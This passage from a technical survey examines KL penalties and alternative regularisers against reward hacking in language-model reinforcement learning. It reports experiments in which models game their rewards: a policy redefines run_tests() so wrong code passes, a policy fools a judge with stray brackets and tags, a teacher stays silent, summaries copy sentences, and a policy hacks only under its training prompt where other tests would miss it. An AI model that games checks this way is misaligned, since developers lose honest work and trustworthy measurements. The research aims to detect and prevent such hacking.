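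Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that explains what the people have done so far.
2. Change it so that it behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues as much reward as possible.
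3. Both programs fit all the past data equally well, so only the length of the added instruction separates them.
4. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the changed program keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that follows it after the event pays about 14 nats in total.

An imitator trained without examples of how people act in a new situation still assigns a small probability to their behaving in some simple, unfamiliar way, and reinforcement learning can amplify that probability. The policy incurs the KL penalty for switching to such behaviour only once, however long it then continues. More training data helps only because new events become more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly.

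The theorem applies to language-model training only if the reference model resembles this ideal predictor, the policy can find the best strategy, and new events are simple to describe. The behaviour that earns near-maximal reward must also be bad, which depends on the reward. The ideal predictor cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues present the theorem as a warning about increasingly careful predictors rather than a description of current ones.

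### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Their policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, which was also the reference model, wrote the student's. After each student reply, the teacher's reward was a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

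A fixed KL penalty coefficient β had not worked in their attempts. Once the policy found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a larger penalty stopped it from learning anything. They therefore built a limit into the policy itself, so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also gave empty replies, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies and more reward into the 256 tokens. At 10 nats, it used the same strategy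 only part of the time.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the 20-nat teacher won 11.3% of comparisons with plain Mixtral, and the 10-nat teacher won 15.3%. A policy 10 nats from its reference model can almost always show a behaviour that the reference model shows one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than its KL divergence from Mixtral suggests.

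With a total KL budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent, even though the longer conversations had a lower KL per token. A low average KL per token therefore does not indicate that the policy behaves normally.

The experiment shows that a policy can redirect a reference model into a simple pattern with only a small KL distance, but not that high-reward strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The reference was also a base model continuing a transcript, and a model trained to answer as an assistant might give silence a much lower probability.

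Cohen and colleagues propose a different, theoretical reference. It uses a set of plausible explanations of the people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives an action 50% and another 0.1%, it gets 0.1%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, a policy's divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the people's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on an ensemble of ordinary models where a failure could be catastrophic.

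### Charging more for rare outputs

Another option is to keep the reference model and change the penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm. In the one-in-a-billion example, the ratio for the overrated response is 10 million. The KL divergence is 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

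Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour. They place no limit on how far the two may disagree elsewhere. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference, they prove that

$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof standardises both rewards, so the proxy minus $\rho$ times the gold reward has variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change this difference's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the result.

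If ρ is 0.8 and ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, the overrated response raises the proxy by 10, but the subtracted term is $0.6\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 190. A policy trained on this objective would avoid the response. The theorem requires only finite variances, so it covers some heavy-tailed errors, including the $1/s^3$ case above.

When the right-hand side is positive, the gold reward has certainly improved, but this condition is hard to meet. The table applies the bound to best-of-n sampling for one prompt, with ρ = 0.8 and proxy scores that follow a bell curve. The last column uses a sharper bound from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which calculates the worst gold reward compatible with the correlation.

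| Best of | KL (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gold gain | With the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 2.07 | none | none |

The guarantee disappears by 2.5 nats. At 10 nats, a common distance in RLHF, $\chi^2$ is at least $e^{10}-1$, or about 22,000, and the proxy would have to rise by at least 89 standard deviations for the guarantee to hold. A language model's policy would have to stay within a few nats of the reference model per response, and the developer would need gold judgements of the reference model's responses to estimate ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never becomes positive.

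The KL penalty may still be useful without the guarantee. In the chatbot experiment, which used a larger reward model as the gold reward, the KL penalty gave a median gold reward of 16.81 at its best coefficient. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty gave 9.16. The chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 at its best coefficient, but the difference is small compared with the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds.

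*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests a related penalty, the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. The experiment trained policies while attacking the reward model with token strings. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the gold reward rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. The attack produced the heavy tails, so the result does not show that an ordinary reference model's scores are heavy-tailed.

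### Penalising the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty for agents that act over many steps. An ordinary penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state, or situation, but small differences in action can add up to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

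They therefore apply the divergence to the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This can't be computed exactly in a large environment, so they train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and use its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures. In the diabetes simulation, this gave a true reward of −47,600. A KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. They also prove that for a broad family of penalties on actions alone, including KL and chi-squared, there is an environment where the penalised objective improves while the true reward falls.

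For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two approaches are the same, because the prompt does not depend on the policy and the response is a single action. Occupancy matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment responds unpredictably.

### When no coefficient is right

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) tested whether a KL penalty could pick out the best policy even in principle. It used four gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, each diamond earns a point and each rock loses one, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10.

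The experiment in each gridworld compared a safe reference policy, a good policy trained on the true reward, and a hacking policy trained on the faulty reward. It tested whether any coefficient λ made the faulty reward minus λ times the occupancy divergence highest for the good policy. Suppose that, relative to the reference, the good policy gains 2 points of faulty reward at a divergence of 1, and the hacking policy gains 10 at a divergence of 3. The good policy beats the reference only if λ is below 2 and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 4, so no value of λ works.

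The table gives the share of ten seeds with a workable λ. The policies were partly random, either because they applied a softmax to the actions' estimated values or because they took a random action 5% of the time.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
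| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no seed had a workable coefficient. This doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which protects against doing worse than the reference but doesn't guarantee the best policy. Their tomato-watering experiment improved on its reference, with a true reward of 9.17 compared with 5.86. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies and did not train any with the penalty, so training might have found a useful compromise between them.

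For language models too, a suitable KL coefficient exists only if good answers earn their extra reward with less drift from the reference model than exploits do. Gibberish usually requires a lot of drift, but a slightly more flattering style may require very little.

### Penalising only unsupported tokens

A distance penalty also penalises changes that the reward model can score accurately. Dai and colleagues found that reward models score unfamiliar responses inaccurately, and designed Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, which penalises only tokens outside the reward model's training data.

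Their reward model outputs next-token predictions as well as a score, and it learns those predictions from the responses in its own training data. A token counts as supported if the model gives it a probability above zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so an implementation needs a cutoff. During PPO, the value model learns the ordinary value for supported tokens and the lowest possible value for unsupported ones. In theory, the policy improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens, and the penalty doesn't change the ranking of those tokens.

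Dai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model against proxy reward models of three sizes and scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With their method, proxy and gold reward rose together at all three sizes. The final gold reward was higher than with any other method they tried, including a KL penalty and an ensemble of four reward models. Unsupported tokens stayed rare, but in the other runs they increased sharply as overoptimisation began. The method also avoided overoptimisation at KL distances where every KL penalty they tested had failed to prevent it.

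The method helps if the one-in-a-billion response is rare because of a single bizarre token, since that token gets the lowest value however high the response scores. But a response of thirty tokens, each with a probability of one half, also has a probability of about one in a billion. Every one of its tokens is supported, so the method would not penalise the response even if the reward model badly overrated it.

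The method would work in language-model training only if the reward model's serious errors occurred in text with unsupported tokens and the training prompts resembled those in the reward data. But the proxy also made mistakes on supported responses. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and does not correct preferences that the model learned wrongly.

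## Experiments on reward hacking in fluent text

Readers can easily spot gibberish, loops and empty outputs, but a policy can also raise its score with text that looks normal, such as a sentence copied from the source or a short program that grades itself. Likelihood terms and repetition penalties barely lower the reward for such text, and a KL penalty lowers it only if the reference model rarely writes such text. Experiments from 2019 to 2026 suggest that a KL penalty works best when the exploit is improbable under the reference model but the behaviour the developer wants is not.

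### Copied summaries and a flipped sign

When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise with a KL penalty, the policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained policy's summary 60% of the time for news and 55% for Reddit.

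Copied sentences were usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 29 accurate for news and 26 for Reddit. Policies that started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries copied far less, but only 20 of their news summaries and 11 of their Reddit summaries were accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, with no mention of copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers simply checked for copying because it was quick, which would explain why labellers ranked human summaries so low.

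The KL penalty could not prevent this because GPT-2 already copied sometimes. Before training, 10.4% of its news summaries began with the article's first three words, and afterwards 77.6% did. That change requires a divergence of only about 1.2 nats, which at β = 0.1 subtracts 0.12 points from a reward with a standard deviation of 1. Finishing a copied sentence probably added little to the penalty, since a language model that has begun to copy tends to continue.

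In the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole reward would normally also favour drift and produce incoherent text. But the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty too, so the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run.

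### When an exploit and a correct answer earn the same reward

In RLVR, an exploit that the checker accepts typically earns the same reward as a correct answer. As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty then has the same odds of an exploit versus a correct answer as the reference model, at every β. The table shows the share of exploits among the accepted responses to one prompt.

| Probability under the reference model | Correct answer: 40% | Correct answer: one in a million |
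|---|---|---|
| Exploit: 10% | 20% | 99.999% |
| Exploit: one in a million | 0.0003% | 50% |

The penalty prevents the exploit only in the lower left cell. On a problem the reference model almost never solves, even a very rare exploit can become dominant.

*Wrong the Same Way* tested this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A model with about 100,000 parameters multiplied two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems, and answered with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44.1% of the time, and on average 12.8% of its accepted answers to a problem were wrong. According to the formula, that share should stay at 12.8% for every β.

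Without a KL penalty, whether the share rose or fell depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When each problem accepted its own wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share rose to an average of 16.0% and accuracy averaged 84.0%, though the ten runs varied widely.

The difference arises because all the problems share the model's weights. Suppose the checker accepts 37 for only one problem. Whenever the model answers 37 to any of the other 63, it earns nothing, and training makes 37 less likely on every problem. This doesn't happen if the checker accepts 37 for all the problems. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems for which the checker accepted an answer no longer mattered.

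A KL penalty undid the helpful correction. With a separate wrong answer for each problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the share to its starting value and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The formula for the best policy explains this drop. It gives about 82% correct answers, 11% accepted wrong answers and 7% rejected ones when applied to the distribution that the starting model had learned to match. A smaller β reduces the rejected answers, but even as β approaches zero, the best policy's accuracy can't exceed 87.2%, because 12.8% of the accepted answers are still wrong. Training without the penalty exceeded this limit.

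The penalty should help in the opposite case, where every problem accepts the same wrong answer and training would make that answer more common. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers in that case rose by 60 percentage points. A strong pull towards the reference model would have opposed this rise. The helpful correction also depends on the learning rate. At the two highest rates tested, wrong answers became more common in all ten runs even when only one problem accepted them.

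The same mechanism affects which of a checker's errors a developer should fix first. In one comparison, two repairs each removed 64 accepted wrong answers. Removing the one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing the 64 separate ones gave 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

The model was tiny, its answers were two digits long, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training data. They suggest that shared errors may explain why studies of larger models disagree, but have not tested this. They cite, for example, Plesner and colleagues, who found that checker errors of up to 20% lowered validation reward by less than one point, and Khalifa and colleagues, who found that about 1% of hacking examples in fine-tuning data was enough to prime a model for hacking.

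### A program that grades itself

A coding experiment tests the penalty on a larger model and an exploit the model found by itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming exercises. According to each problem statement, a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but the model could define that function itself. Writing a `run_tests()` that did nothing earned the same 3 points as a correct solution. Such code is valid and readable, so a coherence term is unlikely to penalise it.

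The researchers trained the model with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's request) that told it that it was an expert Python programmer. They compared an ordinary KL penalty with their own method, which penalised drift from the starting model only when this system prompt was absent. They also tried training with a system prompt that described the loophole and permitted its use, hoping that the model would then not hack under other prompts.

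The table gives results on 150 held-out problems, averaged over three seeds, with standard deviations for accuracy. Hacking means redefining the test function while giving a wrong solution.

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking | Hacking when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No added penalty | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
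| KL penalty without the system prompt, weight 0.05 | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt that permits the exploit | 39.1% ± 3.7 | 42.7% | 39.1% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking, but it also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. It probably eliminated hacking by slowing training, because the best policy under this penalty would still hack. The exploit earns 3 points more than a wrong solution, which at β = 0.05 is enough to offset a log-probability 60 nats lower under the starting model. An exploit that the starting model writes one time in a billion is only about 21 nats less probable than a wrong solution, so the best policy would use it on every problem that the model could not solve. GRPO's rescaling changes the 60-nat figure, but not enough to change this conclusion.

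The penalised policy must therefore have stopped far short of its optimum. Training ran for 200 updates, or about 51,000 responses if each batch contained 16 problems with 16 responses each. A policy that stays close to its starting point may never write the exploit in so few attempts, or may write it too rarely to learn from it. Longer training with the same penalty could still end in hacking.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that their penalty works by making the exploit rarer under all prompts, which gives reinforcement learning fewer chances to reward it. But when they fine-tuned the same model directly on examples of hacking, a similar penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, while the model still hacked 74.2% of the time under the training prompt. If reinforcement learning found and reinforced an exploit, their penalty might only confine it to the training prompt, and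 tests with other prompts would not detect it.

The accuracy results don't clearly favour either penalty. The 3.5-point gap is about five problems out of 150, and the spreads overlap. The researchers tried four weights for their own penalty but report only one for the ordinary KL penalty. Their penalty held the hacking rate at or below 0.7% even at a weight of 0.01, except under a prompt that invited hacking, and larger weights lowered accuracy. A weaker ordinary penalty might have shown the same pattern.

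Another approach is to detect exploits and act on them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares several such methods on Qwen3-4B, including penalties for responses in which hacking is detected. One of its two tasks lets the model overwrite its tests, and the other partly rewards sycophancy in medical conversations. A KL penalty would have more difficulty preventing sycophancy, since the starting model probably flatters users far more often than it rewrites test functions.

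### A judge that brackets and tags could fool

When a language model assigns the reward, an exploit can score higher than an honest answer. In the school mathematics experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described earlier, a KL penalty mattered far more with a language model as the judge than with a rule-based checker. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a smaller policy and gradient regularisation, an alternative to the penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge had access to the true answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to get undeserved high ratings by using excess brackets and invented HTML tags.

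| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped most with the larger model and the judge. This model could already solve over a third of the problems and presumably wrote few stray tags, so the penalty affected the exploit more than the useful behaviour. The smaller model started at 3.0% and had to change much more. The penalty lowered its score by 8 points under the rule and raised it by less than 4 under the judge, a difference within the variation between seeds.

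The comparison is somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. The researchers used β = 0.05 without tuning it for mathematics. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but they tried two learning rates with gradient regularisation. They report results from several seeds only for the smaller model.

They did tune both methods in a separate experiment on general instructions, where the reward model learned from GPT-4.1-nano's preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

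| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty clearly helped at all three sizes, but in the judge experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, described earlier, no weight up to 0.1 reduced hacking. GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so a policy that exploited GPT-4.1-nano's preferences would not be detectable from the win rates.

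### Regularising the gradient instead of the distance

Gradient regularisation does not measure drift and needs no reference model. It subtracts the squared size of the gradient from the objective:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the term. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot, so the term steers training towards flat regions. The researchers attribute the success of reference resets to the same effect.

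Ackermann and colleagues connect flatness to the accuracy of the reward model in three steps:

1. At a flat optimum, small changes in the weights hardly alter the average reward.
2. Under their assumptions, it follows that similar responses from the policy rarely receive very different proxy scores.
3. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a large gap in proxy score between two of them must be an error, so fewer such gaps mean fewer errors of this kind.

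Let $P$ be the probability that two of the policy's responses lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy score. If true quality can differ by at most $L\delta$ over that distance, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, then the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$$

With $K=3$ and $L\delta=0.5$, this is about $0.22P$. If a tenth of all pairs had such a gap, the excess loss would be at least 0.022.

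The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space and the policy as a bell curve around one of them, but language models don't work this way. True quality can also change abruptly, since altering one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Nor does the argument cover regions where the reward model is wrong but its scores barely change between similar responses. If a reward model overrated every kind of flattery by the same amount, similar flattering responses would get similar scores, and gradient regularisation might even favour them. The researchers acknowledge the general problem but did not observe it in their experiments.

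To apply the method, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to reduce the gradient's size. The second computation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Developers can also benefit from logging the size of the gradient in runs that don't use this method. In the runs with a judge and no penalty, the gradient grew as hacking began and true accuracy fell. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the true reward. However, a small gradient does not prove that the policy is behaving well, because it may have settled in a region that is flat but wrong.

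### Labelling the exploits that training will reach

A developer can also correct the reward before training, but the usual way of collecting labels tends to miss rare exploits. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show why with a simple model. Suppose the starting policy writes a bad output one time in a thousand, and the judge scores bad outputs one point above good ones when they should score one point below. The judge looks accurate because its mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is only 0.004. But the policy that maximizes the judge's score under a KL penalty writes bad outputs 13% of the time at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

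People could find and correct the judge's errors by labelling outputs, but the starting policy produces few bad outputs to label. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad outputs, all equally likely, and each label corrects the judge on only one output. Under the researchers' theorem, even after 1.8 million labels on the starting policy's outputs, there is a 95% probability that enough errors would remain for the best policy at β = 0.1 to write bad outputs at least 21% of the time.

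Their alternative, envelope sampling, first optimises a policy against the uncorrected judge. It then draws outputs from that policy for people to label, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. In the example, about 20,000 labels would be enough to find every bad output with 95% probability. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because a real reward model generalises from each label to similar outputs. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels on the starting model's outputs left the hacking in place, while labels from envelope sampling reduced it.

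Whether a KL penalty will be enough depends on how probable the exploit is under the reference model, which developers rarely know. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, are studying whether importance sampling can estimate this probability. The method draws responses from a distribution in which hacks are common, then corrects for how much rarer they are under the reference model. If the estimated rate were so low that a training run would be very unlikely to produce a single hack, the developer could have some confidence in that run. However, a huge number of different texts can carry out the same hack, and the estimate will be too low if the sampling distribution misses the most common ones.
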